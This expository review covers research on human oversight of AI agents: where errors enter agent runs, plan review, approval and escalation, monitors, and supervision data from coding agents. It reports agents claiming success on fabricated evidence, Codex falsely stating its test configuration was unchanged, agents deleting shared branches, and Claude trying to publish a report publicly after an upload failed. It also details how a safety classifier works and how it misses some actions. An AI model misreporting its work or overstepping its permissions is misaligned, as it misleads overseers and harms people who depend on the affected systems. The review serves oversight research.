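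Although these medians are five steps apart, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return, when a reviewer could still save the run, was only one step. In 39% of the failed runs there was no gap, while in 20% the agent could still have recovered more than ten steps after the error. A fixed delay between an error and a check would therefore suit few of these runs.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead restarted agents from points inside failed runs and looked for the step at which the chance of success fell most.

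| Study | Failed runs | Point marked | Median position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | 88, answering questions | Earliest fault that reaches the failure | 18% of the run |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,184, command-line tasks | Error that determined the failure | Step 7, in runs with a median of 27 steps |
| Shen and colleagues | 47, repairing software | Largest fall in the chance of success | 28% of the run |

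The lowest figure owes something to its definition. Suppose that a run contains *k* faults that all reach the failure, scattered evenly at random. The median position of the earliest is then

1 − 0.5^(1/*k*),

which is 0.29 for two faults, 0.21 for three and 0.16 for four. A median of 18% could therefore arise even if agents were no more likely to go wrong early than late. This explanation doesn't fit the other two rows, because neither group was looking for the first fault, and both still found the critical step about a quarter of the way through. So the early position is probably real, at least for these kinds of task. It also varies with the design of the system. In the 220 failed runs that Chen and colleagues collected, the decisive steps cluster near the beginning in Magentic-One and in SWE-Agent, a programming agent, but are spread throughout the run in CaptainAgent, which goes on choosing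 team members and revising plans as it works.

Wang and colleagues' figures are weaker still because Claude annotated the runs they used, and no person has yet checked a sample of the annotations. In 59% of the runs, Claude placed the error's origin within one step of the step that experts marked as decisive, which is reassuring but far from close agreement.

The other problem is a software fault. Wang and colleagues searched the text of all 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When and found that 26 (45%) crashed when the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the experimenters' program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human experts had nonetheless blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of the 25. The crashes cannot explain why the origins look early, because cutting a run short makes each error fall proportionally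 later in it. But they make it less certain that the origin caused the failure, because the agents might have recovered if the run had continued.

### What happens to an error after it enters

In the study by Wang and colleagues, agents reused the error at a median of five recorded points between its origin and the symptom. Often, one agent formed a wrong belief and passed it on in a message, and another agent acted on it. Misread observations took a median of 8.5 steps to produce a symptom, compared with 5 for invented information. The wrong rent in the housing report is a misread observation.

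The agents could often have corrected their own errors. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the symptom appeared, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned it. In 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on, as when a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

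Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their figures cannot show that ignoring evidence makes a run fail. Successful runs might contain just as much ignored evidence. Zhao and colleagues compared successful and failed runs, and found visible signs of error in 74% of the successful runs and 72% of the failed ones. They report that agents responded to at least one sign in time in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. These percentages presumably count only runs that had a sign. Part of the gap comes from how responses were counted. In many failed runs, the first sign came after the point of no return, when a response no longer counted, while successful runs have no such point. The difference in attentiveness is therefore probably smaller than the percentages suggest.

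Noticing a problem was not enough to fix it either. In 29 of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, and in 34 there was a response, usually a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken assumption behind it, then repeated the same loop in a different form. In 56 runs the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so an agent restored to an earlier state would have repeated it. A reviewer who tells the agent to try again may get the same result unless she also says which assumption is wrong.

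A run may look better after it passes the point of no return, when it can no longer be saved. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 82% of the failed runs continued well beyond that point. Repairing the wrong problem used up 39% of the wasted steps, more than any other habit. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success based on made-up evidence, and 84% of this fabrication began at or after the point of no return. Someone who sees only the end of such a run therefore has to see through a false report of success as well as find the original error.

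*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 ways in which teams of agents fail. This classification mainly describes what is visible at this late stage. Five of the failures concern the specification and design of the system, such as not following the task instructions or repeating steps. Six concern relations between agents, such as withholding information or ignoring another agent's message. Three concern verification: stopping too soon, checking too little and checking wrongly.

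These labels are little help in deciding where to put a check. Wang and colleagues applied the label "incorrect verification" to 44 of their runs. The verifier had accepted a wrong decision in 16 of them, a fabrication in 16, a corrupted handover between agents in six, a misread observation in four and a defective task description in two. A reviewer has to ask for the source of a claim to catch a fabrication, but catching a corrupted handover requires comparing the question the agents answered with the one the user asked.

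### Restarting the agent in the middle

Annotators who read a trajectory decide with hindsight which step mattered. Shen and colleagues tried to measure it. Let V(*t*) be the probability that an agent succeeds if it continues from its situation after step *t* with the steps it has left. Before the first step, V(0) is the agent's ordinary success rate on the task, and at the end of a failed run V is zero. The loss at a given step is

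V(*t* − 1) − V(*t*),

and over a failed run the losses add up to V(0). Each step can then have its own share of the blame. A negative loss means that the agent partly recovered.

Researchers ran an agent eight times on each of 150 software repair tasks and selected failed runs from the tasks it had solved two to six times. For each of 47 such runs, they recreated the state of the computer at chosen steps by replaying the recorded commands. They then gave the agent its own history and let it continue, repeating this an average of 331 times per run. In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from just before step 6 and in none of 32 from just after it. At step 6 the agent had only searched for a file, but the search led it to focus on the wrong part of the program.

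This was typical. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest loss came at or before the agent's first edit, while it was still exploring. Of the steps with the largest loss, 81% only read something, but so did 75% of all steps, so the type of action barely helps a reviewer find them. The point of no return came a median of six steps after the largest loss. Shen and colleagues defined it as the earliest step from which they could say, with 95% confidence, that the chance of success stayed at or below 15%. A person who reviews only the agent's code changes will often see the first one after the largest loss has already happened.

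Many failures had no single critical step. In 30 of the 47 runs, no step accounted for half of the loss. The agent's chances of success fell gradually in these runs, so the error can't be traced precisely to one step. When Shen and colleagues simulated repetitions of their own procedure, only 28% of the repetitions identified the exact step with the largest loss.

The researchers also asked four OpenAI models to read the trajectories and mark the first mistake. They directly measured the agent's chance of success at 95 of the marked steps, and it did not fall at 64 of them (67%). The two newest models also marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A human annotator marked a mistake in only one of those ten. In the failed runs, however, the chance of success did not fall at half of the annotator's measured steps.

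The marked steps may still have been harmful, because V compares a step with what the same agent usually does. Suppose an agent misreads the annual rent as a monthly one nine times out of ten, and its report is right whenever it reads the figure correctly. V is 0.1 before the agent extracts the figure and zero after the misreading, so the recorded loss is only 0.1. A person who corrected the figure would raise the chance of a correct report from zero to one. An error the agent almost always makes therefore causes only a small drop in the curve, even though it may be the most valuable one for a person to correct.

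The measurements work for their intended purpose of deciding when to abandon a run and start again. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting at the right moment would raise the success rate from 44% to 57% on the affected tasks. When they actually restarted 30 of the runs, using only the steps that remained, 39% of the new attempts succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had continued. Restarting wherever a model marked a mistake lowered the calculated success rate by three to eight percentage points, partly because it interrupted runs that were going well. But a person supervising a live run doesn't have hundreds of continuations to consult, and none of these experiments measured what happens when a person corrects the step.

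### Finding the faulty step in the record

An office that wants to learn from failures where to put its checks needs someone to find the faulty steps. Three experts spent 84 hours on the 184 runs in Who&When, or nearly half an hour per run. They sometimes had to visit the same websites as an agent to tell whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Zhang and colleagues then tried to automate the work with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the faulty step, 14.2%. On the longest runs, those of 93 steps or more, step accuracy was close to zero.

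Chen and colleagues show that much of the difficulty came from incomplete records. Who&When includes what each agent wrote but not everything it was given, and they estimate that this prevents a reliable judgement in at least 21% of the cases. In their own collection, which includes the inputs, an AI investigator found the right step 30% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 17% when they hid the inputs and the description of the system. Letting the investigator re-run parts of the task raised its accuracy only to 33%. People who review a stage probably face the same limit, since an agent's output may look reasonable to someone who doesn't know what the agent was given.

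Early errors can be harder to trace. In Magentic-One, the investigator found 8% of the decisive steps that lay in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad initial plan becomes apparent only after later attempts have failed, whereas a late error tends to leave a visible contradiction nearby. The investigator's accuracy was about the same throughout the run in the other two systems, so the pattern does not hold for all designs.

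### Which controls would have reached the fault

For each of the 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues also recorded which kinds of control could have detected the error and acted on it. A run could have several such controls, but only one could count as the most direct.

| Control | What it does | Would have reached the fault | Most direct control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent judge | Reads outputs and evidence that the agent did not use | 74% | 11 runs |
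| Task contract | Fixes the goal, limits and acceptance criteria at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Check against the environment | Tests a belief before the agent acts on it | 43% | 17 runs |
| Stopping rule | Ends loops and stalled runs | 40% | 14 runs |
| Provenance | Records a source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | Lets a person inspect effects and evidence, and veto | 33% | 0 runs |
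| Runtime policy | Blocks forbidden actions | 32% | 3 runs |
| Tests | Compare the result with a fixed requirement | 21% | 8 runs |
| Coordination protocol | Enforces the rules for messages and handovers | 19% | 4 runs |
| Separation of information | Keeps untrusted data from steering the agent | 4% | 1 run |
| Saved states | Restore an earlier situation | 1% | 0 runs |

The percentages, which look poor for human review, are judgements that an AI annotator made from written definitions of the controls. Wang and colleagues did not re-run any task with a control in place, and they say only such a test could show whether the control would have prevented the failure.

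The definitions also give the independent judge an advantage, because it may read the whole trajectory while the human reviewer gets a prepared packet of effects and evidence. A person who read the whole trajectory would have the same chance to notice the contradiction, given enough time and attention. People can also do several of the other jobs in the table. An editor who opens the source of the rent figure is checking provenance, and an economist who lists what the report must contain is writing a task contract. The table is therefore better evidence about what needs checking than about whether a person or a machine should check it.

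The choice of runs probably also lowers the figure for human review. All of them took place in sandboxes, closed environments where an agent can do little damage, and in 92 of the 95 no action touched a shared or outside system. In those 92, human review could not add value by stopping a payment or an email, because the agent sent neither.

The task contract row shows that a control can act at a different stage from the one where the fault enters. Only 13 of the faults entered during setup, but a contract fixed at that stage would have reached 64 runs, because later checks could compare the work with it.

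### Why an early error can escape an early check

If most errors enter early, an early checkpoint seems the obvious answer. But a checkpoint can only catch errors that have already happened. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of failed runs whose origin lies before point *x*, and let *d*(*x*) be the probability that a reviewer at *x* recognises an error that is already there. A single check at *x* then catches the origin in a share

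*F*(*x*) × *d*(*x*)

of the failed runs. In the Who&When runs, a check 18% of the way through comes too soon for half of the origins, while a check at the end comes after all of them. The early check therefore finds more errors only if the reviewer is more than twice as likely to recognise an error there as at the end. It may still be the better choice if early repairs are much cheaper or if the agent is about to do something irreversible.

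Errors may well be harder to recognize early on. In 32 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the trajectory already contained evidence against the error when the error entered. In another 36, the evidence appeared later but before the symptom, and in the remaining 27 it did not appear before the symptom. In about two thirds of the runs, then, a reviewer who relied on the trajectory alone would have had no grounds to object when the error entered. She could do better by using outside evidence, such as the source of the rent figure, but she would have to know which of many plausible statements to check.

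Wang and colleagues also found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in more than a quarter of the runs (they give the number as 26 in one place and 34 in another). Correcting the first fault perfectly might not have prevented those failures.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a monitor, an AI model that read only the first part of a run, could recognise failure early. They showed it 2,659 partial runs, drawn from 300 failed and 300 successful runs, and asked whether each had already passed its point of no return. Its positive answers were right 82% of the time. But it recognised only 18% of the runs that were already lost when given just the task's name, and 29% when given the task's main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no return.

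That last figure is less damning than it looks, because the researchers asked the monitor whether the run was already lost, so an early warning counted as a wrong answer. A monitor that looked for errors the agent could still repair might give more warnings, but also more false alarms. Giving the monitor the requirements raised its recognition of runs in which the agent had ignored an explicit instruction from 3% to 22%. It made little difference for environment errors, such as a blocked connection, because the agent's behaviour already showed the trouble. A human reviewer who sees the agent's work without the original request is likely to miss ignored instructions too.

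An early reviewer also has to decide which errors are worth interrupting a run for. In the same study, agents made and repaired at least one error in 71% of the successful runs, and the repair took a median of five steps. A reviewer who stopped every run at its first error would have interrupted most of the runs that were going to succeed.

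## Review before the machine starts

Before an agent starts work, a reviewer can check only what people have asked it to do and how it proposes to do it. This review can help catch faults that enter later. Wang and colleagues traced 95 faults, of which only 13 entered during setup. But by their count, a task contract fixed at the start could have helped in 64 of the affected runs, because later checks could have compared the work with it.

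In the housing example, the office can settle four things in advance. The goal is what the report is for, such as telling tenants how fast their costs have risen. The acceptance criteria state what a good report must have, such as a monthly figure for every rent, with a source that a reader can open. The permissions set what the agent may do, so it might be allowed to read any public website but not to publish anything. The plan lists the steps the agent intends to take. Software can enforce permissions whatever the agent does, but a line in a plan has an effect only if the agent follows it.

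### One plan review, step by step

Suppose the office's economist asks for the report, and the agent replies with six steps and a list of assumptions. It has assumed that "housing costs" means rents, that the report covers ten years, and that all the sources give monthly figures. The economist knows that one statistical office publishes annual rents, so she deletes the assumption about monthly figures and adds a step in which the agent records the unit of every figure. She also decides that the report should cover mortgages, which the agent could not have learned from any source.

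*AgentClick* (2026) describes an interface for this stage, in which a person inspects, edits and approves the plan itself instead of explaining the changes in a chat. After the economist approves the edited plan, it becomes the standard for later checks. Checking only that the agent has completed each step can miss errors, because an agent can tick off "record the unit of every figure" and still leave an annual rent in the table. *Task-State Governance* (2026) therefore proposes a verifier that checks the current state of the application rather than progress through the plan. It tests whether the required changes are there and whether everything the agent had to leave alone is unchanged. For the housing report, the equivalent is checking that every rent in the finished table is monthly.

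A list of assumptions helps only if the reviewer thinks about it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested ways to make 214 participants do this. For each of five writing tasks, participants read an AI system's plan and draft and judged whether they were ready to use. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which the draft repeated. Before the final judgement, one group had to pick a step and work out what the AI system had assumed. Another had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

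The question about assumptions reduced overreliance (accepting flawed work) the most, and it did not add to participants' mental load. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, however. Asking both questions brought no clear benefit and may have done harm. The experiment shows how to question a plan, but because everyone had already seen the draft, it does not show whether to do so before the work begins. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for an interface that simply displayed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. People may gain more from working out an assumption than from reading it, though the two studies used different tasks.

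### What happened when people edited plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured what happens when people can edit a plan before an agent carries it out. The researchers divided 248 online participants into four groups. One group left both planning and execution to the agent, one could edit the plan, one could correct the agent's actions as it worked, and one could do both. Everyone did the same six everyday tasks in a simulation, with an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant it covered every requirement and detail. They chose three tasks where the agent's plan had flaws and three where it was rated 5.

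| Task | Rating of the machine's plan | Correct results: no involvement | Plan only | Execution only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange currency | 2 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
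| Average | 3.8 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing the plan clearly helped on one task. The currency task called for two transactions, but the machine's plan put both in one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, and the tutorial had explained the rule, but only about one run in eight or ten was correct.

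On the alarm task, editing worsened a plan that had needed no changes. Among participants who could edit only the plan, its average rating fell from 5.0 to 4.3 and the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75%. Across all six tasks, editing lowered the average rating from 3.8 to 3.6 or 3.7 and made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. Ratings could hardly have risen on the three tasks with good plans, because those plans started at or near the top rating. But participants also used the delete button 394 times and the add button 183 times, and one called the plans "far, far too detailed". Some of them probably deleted details that the agent needed. Planning also made the work more mentally demanding, hurried and frustrating.

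Correcting the agent during execution made a significant difference only on the trip task, where the plan was good but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. He et al. conclude that involving people in execution brings more consistent benefits than involving them in planning, but the averages in the table offer little support for this.

Participants were poor at telling good plans from flawed ones. For each plan, they said whether they trusted it to lead to a correct outcome. In the two groups that could not edit, people trusted on average 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the good ones. Letting people edit the plans did not help them match their trust to the plans' quality, and on the alarm task the match was worse. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

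However, the study's measure of trust is harsher than it should be. It counts trust in any plan rated below 5 as a mistake, but the flawed plan for the credit card bill produced a correct result 78% of the time without human help. It also counts trust in the trip plan as correct, although that plan failed in 94% of the automatic runs. Trust was still misplaced on the currency task, where about five in six of the participants who could not edit trusted a plan that never worked.

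Newer agents write better plans than GPT-3.5-turbo did, so their plans have fewer flaws to fix and more good steps that an edit could damage. The experiment also didn't test how plan review lets people decide what a correct result would be, as the economist does when she adds mortgages to the housing report. The researchers set every goal and held an answer key, so participants could only correct the plan or damage it.

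### Asking before dependent work begins

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a set of reviews into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them, the ambiguity review, starts after the agent reads a plan it intends to carry out. The agent checks whether the task and the plan settle the objective, evaluation criteria, permissible changes and conditions for accepting the result. If an important choice is still open, the agent must ask the user before doing any work that depends on the answer.

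In one test, Codex had to choose the best setting for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. The plan mentioned accuracy, the share of all cases the program sorts correctly, and recall, the share of the target cases it finds, but did not specify which mattered more. One setting gave 70% accuracy and 100% recall, the other 80% accuracy and 33% recall. Without the review, Codex chose accuracy, delivered the second setting and explained its assumption only in the final message. With the review, it stopped to ask which measure mattered more.

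The user chose accuracy, which the agent had also assumed in the other run. The question therefore changed who made the decision and when, but probably not the delivered setting. For a program that looks for a dangerous defect, a user might well have answered differently. Sun and colleagues ran only five such cases, each once with the reviews and once without, and only this one tested the ambiguity review, so the cases show how the design works without establishing how often it helps.

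Whether a question is worth asking depends on what a wrong guess would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the agent guesses wrongly, *R* the time needed to redo the work after a wrong guess, and *c* the time the person needs to answer. Asking saves time on average when

*pR* > *c*.

If the economist needs two minutes to say whether mortgages belong in the report, and a wrong guess means an hour of rework, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above one in thirty. The rework time, *R*, grows as more work depends on the choice, so asking saves the most time before that work begins.

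The calculation assumes the agent knows which questions are open. Sun and colleagues tested a related skill by deleting requirements from the descriptions of finished software. They gave AI models the incomplete description and the code, and asked whether the user needed to hear about a decision the description left open. The models raised an alert for 64% to 84% of the samples that warranted one and for 16% to 28% of those that did not, depending on the model and on how the researchers organised the evidence.

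If ten reports in a hundred contain a gap that matters, a model that flags 80% of real gaps and raises a false alarm in 16% of the other cases will produce about 22 questions, eight of them warranted. At two minutes each, the questions take about 45 minutes of the economist's time, so they save her time overall if each gap they find would otherwise have taken her at least six minutes. An agent that has not started work would probably do worse than these models, because they had finished code that showed which choices somebody had made.

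### Who decides what counts as success

The choice between accuracy and recall had no right answer for the agent to look up. *VALG*, the system for research in machine-learning theory, divides work between people and machines according to whether such an answer exists. After the literature survey, the selection of ideas and the formal statement of the theorem, an expert can approve the result, edit it or send it back with comments. The formal statement stage produces a "theorem contract", which fixes the notation, assumptions, range of cases and exactly one goal.

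From then on, the AI reviewers check the proof against this contract, first the outline, then whether the parts could fit together, and then each step. Once the proof is complete, four more reviewers look for missing links, invalid derivations, misused citations and boundary cases where the theorem might fail. The contract also guards against a system proving an easier theorem and presenting it as the answer when it cannot prove the original. If the theorem itself is flawed, *VALG* opens a new version and records how it differs from the original problem.

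The reasoning behind this division applies outside mathematics. Once people have fixed a criterion, one machine can apply it and another can check the result, but before then more checking doesn't help because there is nothing to check against. Human judgement therefore matters most where the criterion is undecided. In the housing report, an AI reviewer can test whether every rent is monthly, but the office has to decide whether the report is about tenants or about everyone who pays for a home.

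*VALG*'s results are consistent with this principle but do not test it. On nine open research problems, the system produced 22 candidate theorems. Two runs matched the full scope of the original problem, and the other seven yielded special cases or other partial results. People had only roughly audited the proofs, and nobody compared this division of labour with another. *VALG* also has an autopilot mode that approves every human checkpoint by default, which removes the expert from the decisions the design reserves for her.

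A person who makes these decisions also has to understand them. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals at a technology company half an hour and an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, which was stated in the instructions, so someone had to choose a stand-in for leaving. Left alone, the agent created one from the same variables it then used for the prediction, so its reported accuracy of about 90% or more was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 handed in work with this circular reasoning. Afterwards, eight of the 20 could not say whether the data recorded departures.

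Ma and colleagues summarize the effect of expertise as "experts decide, novices approve". Two experts noticed that their own model was circular, and no novice did. But deciding takes time. When time ran out, the seven participants who understood their work best had completed an average of 30% of the required output, while the eleven who understood it less well had completed 76%. The sample is small and comes from one company, and some of the experts delegated everything and understood nothing. Still, having a novice approve an agent's definition of success may add little beyond formal approval.

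### What an approved plan cannot settle

Even a good plan leaves much to be decided during execution. In the study by He and colleagues, 235 of the 717 runs with a top-rated plan still ended in a wrong result. In nearly half of these failures the agent entered a wrong value, and in nearly all the others it failed to produce a valid action. A reviewer could not have seen either problem in the plan. In the currency task, the fault was in the plan itself, which was a step short. Participants who noticed this during execution could not add the step, because the experiment did not allow changes to the plan once work had begun.

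He and colleagues suggest a trial run, after which the person decides whether the plan needs revision. An office that produces 500 local reports could let the agent draft one and approve the plan for the rest after reading it. Such a trial is harder to arrange when each task is new. In *VALG*, one approach to a problem about tensors (arrays of numbers with three or more dimensions) produced a theorem only on its seventh idea, after 76 hours. An expert who wanted to control the choice of theorem would presumably have had to return to it several times, so some decisions made before the work starts come up again during it.

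An agent may also depart from an approved plan without anyone noticing. In another of Sun and colleagues' cases, Codex had to compare a new search method with a saved baseline on 24 problems. A permission error crashed the program, and the agent switched to a backup routine. The baseline had used a separate stream of random numbers for each problem, but the backup used one stream for all of them, so the two methods were no longer tested under the same conditions. With the reviews switched on, the agent compared the backup code with the baseline's, restored the separate streams and reran the test. The new method beat the baseline either way. Without the reviews, the agent's final report mentioned the backup routine but stated that the configuration and random seed were the same, so a person checking the report against the plan would have seen no reason to object.

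## Review while the machine is working

Nobody could have seen Codex's switch to a backup routine by reviewing the plan. A person can correct such a choice during the run only if something brings her in, and agent designers have four ways to do that.

With *approval*, the agent stops before a particular action and waits for permission. For example, the housing agent might have to show the editor the finished page before publishing it. With a *question*, the agent stops to ask about something unclear, such as whether rents should include heating. In an *interruption*, a person watching the run stops it. In an *escalation*, a separate program checks the agent's actions and alerts a person when it finds a problem.

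| Mechanism | What triggers it | What the person sees | If nobody responds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | A rule that covers the next action | The proposed action | The action waits |
| Question | The agent's own doubt | A question, often with options | The agent waits, or continues on a guess |
| Interruption | Something a watching person notices | The log of actions as it grows | The run continues |
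| Escalation | An automatic check | The actions that the check blocked | The run stops, if the designer chose a safe default |

The last column matters because the reviewer may be away. If the agent needs the editor's approval to publish and she is at lunch, the report is late, but if the office relies on her to interrupt, the report goes out with whatever errors it contains. A system that treats an unanswered request as consent after ten minutes no longer requires her approval and only gives her a chance to interrupt.

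Kay wanted his translation program to ask questions midway, but this depends on the agent noticing its own doubt. Anthropic had Claude classify why it stopped work in half a million turns of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Claude therefore asks more where we would expect more doubt, but the figures don't include the times when it should have asked but carried on instead.

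Escalation spares the person most approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. The agent can read files and edit those in its own project without a check. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to a classifier with two stages. A fast filter checks each action and errs towards blocking, then a slower model examines whatever the filter flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. The program asks the user to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the run has no user, it ends at that point.

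In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, false alarms alone would reach twenty only after about 5,000 harmless calls. But the classifier also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A person who waits for escalation therefore sees repeated trouble but misses an isolated dangerous action that the classifier wrongly allows.

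### Actions that a saved state cannot undo

Mandatory approval makes most sense just before an irreversible action, especially one that affects people or systems outside the task. Restarting the agent from a saved state may restore the conversation, the agent's place in the task and the files in its workspace, but it does not reverse such an action. If the housing agent publishes a wrong rent and the office restores the state from a minute earlier, readers may already have copied the figure.

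Restoring the agent can even add to the damage. Suppose it had also emailed the report to 300 journalists. The restored agent has no memory of the email and may send it again, unless the office keeps a record of outgoing messages that the restoration doesn't erase. The office can publish a correction, just as a bank can refund a payment and an administrator can cancel a leaked password. But each of these is a further action that takes time or money, and the journalists will still remember what they read.

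A short calculation shows which actions deserve a checkpoint. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is wrong and *d* the probability that the reviewer recognises a wrong one. Let *L* be the loss that would remain after the best later repair, and *c* the cost of the review. Approval is worthwhile when

*pdL* > *c*.

If the office keeps earlier versions of a file, *L* is close to zero for an edit to that file, and the editor can just as well review it later. But a report may need her approval before it is published. Suppose one report in fifty is wrong, the editor recognises 80% of the wrong ones, and she spends five minutes checking each report. Approval is then worth the time once a wrong publication would cause the office a little over five hours of work.

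It can be hard to tell that an action is irreversible. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents took more initiative than the user intended. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a shared server, and another tried to alter a live database. An agent may also believe it is working on a test copy when other people depend on the files. Requiring approval for all deletions would stop a good deal of harmless tidying, and the person who approves a deletion needs to know who else uses the files.

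An AI system may also take an external action to get around an ordinary obstacle. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. A review of the finished work would have come too late to prevent the leak, and a review of the plan would presumably have found only the upload to the internal drive.

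### What approval leaves for the person to do

Psychologists and engineers had studied how to divide work between people and machines, or *function allocation*, for decades before language models could act as agents. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each to a different degree. In the housing office, the agent might find the sources and convert the annual rents into monthly ones, while the economist chooses which series to use and the editor publishes the report.

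Parasuraman and colleagues hold that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They therefore judge a design first by its effects on the people who work with it: their mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skills. The machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors come second. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that designers can deliberately set an agent's level of autonomy, which need not rise with its capability.

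An approval request comes after the agent has found the information, analysed it and chosen an action, but before it acts, so the person has only a veto. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey's (2014) meta-analysis of 18 experiments suggests that this puts the person in a poor position. More automation improved routine performance and, less strongly, reduced workload. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it did worse and had less *situation awareness*, meaning they knew less about what was happening and what it implied. The harm was most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing the action.

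If that result carries over to agents, asking users a question may be better for them than asking for approval. A user who picks between two approaches still makes the choice, although Claude selected the options, but when she is asked to approve a command, she has to reconstruct the choice behind it before she can judge it.

It is uncertain whether the finding carries over to today's agents, which the experiments predate by a decade. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with Kaber, another researcher, that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want research to move from artificial situations to the problems faced by designers of real systems. An economist overseeing a coding agent has at least one advantage over a control-room operator, because she can often pause the agent for an hour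 without causing an accident.

Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why the interventions that remain are so hard. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand well enough and leave the rest to the operator, including failures that nobody foresaw. The operator must take over when the situation is most unusual, after long periods with little to do and no practice. The housing economist would have this problem if the agent extracted every rent for a year and then asked her about a source with an unfamiliar definition of rent. She would be the right person to ask, but a year without practice would have made her less able to answer.

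### How people supervise coding agents

Users of coding agents can approve actions one at a time, let them all through automatically, or interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic compared Claude Code users by their number of past sessions, measuring how often they approved every action automatically and how often they interrupted a *turn*, the stretch of work from when Claude starts to when it stops.

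| | Less experienced users | More experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners inspect each action before it happens and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the higher interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users are more watchful. Users who must approve each action can refuse the bad ones, so some later interruptions may just replace those refusals. The comparison also mixes learning with selection, because people who trusted the tool from the start may be the most likely to reach 750 sessions. Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time, so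 some users may just have changed a setting they disliked.

Users made many interruptions for reasons other than catching an error. Claude, which also classified the interruptions, attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupted to supply context or a correction in roughly 3% of turns.

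People were less involved in harder tasks. For agents built by Anthropic's customers, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users may do more of the complex work. At Anthropic, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on employees' most difficult tasks doubled. The figures don't show whether better models, better instructions or easier sessions reduced interventions.

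OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need considerable steering, especially on complex work. The figure is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't quite establish it, because a researcher may step in when the agent is lost or when she has a better idea, and some of the tasks might have succeeded without her. An automatic classifier estimated the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

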